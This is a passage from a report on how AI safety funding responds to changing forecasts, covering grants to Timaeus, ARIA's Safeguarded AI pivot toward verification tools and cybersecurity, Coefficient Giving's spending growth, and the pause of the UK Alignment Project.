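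The supply of organisations can greatly affect a grant's size, as the funding of Timaeus shows. Four people directing money through Manifund, including Kidd, gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023 to study how structure develops inside neural networks during training. It later merged with an organisation called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The grant was four times the budget of the whole 2025 call. Coefficient Giving could hardly have spent $160 million on this research in 2023, however promising it thought the work was, because Timaeus was only just starting.

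### Whether money moved when beliefs did

ARIA is the clearest example of a funder that changed its spending because its forecast changed. When it launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, it hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety. It had reserved £18 million, about 30% of the budget, for a team that would train specialised AI for this purpose.

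In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled that part. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. He now thought ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

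Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million had gone to the programme's mathematical tools. Faster AI progress therefore increased spending on mathematics, although short timelines usually count against slow theoretical work. Dalrymple expected AI to become good at using the tools, which would make them more valuable. The tools are meant for verifying particular software and machines, so the change is not evidence of new support for agent foundations.

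Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA doubted that the builder of the first advanced AI would cooperate, so it looked for other users. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which the people who run those systems could install even if the builder ignored ARIA's work.

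Coefficient Giving's spending has grown as advanced AI has come to seem closer, but that is weaker evidence. Transformer estimated that Coefficient Giving funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. In 2025, it planned to spend $40 million over five months. Shorter timelines could explain the increase, but so could growth in the number of researchers and organisations able to use the money.

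Funding can also stop for reasons unrelated to any forecast. In February 2026, the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the Alignment Project would follow that summer. UK AISI now states in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. The first round drew more than 800 applications, so a lack of interest is an unlikely explanation. A government body may postpone a programme because of its budget or staffing while still believing in the research.
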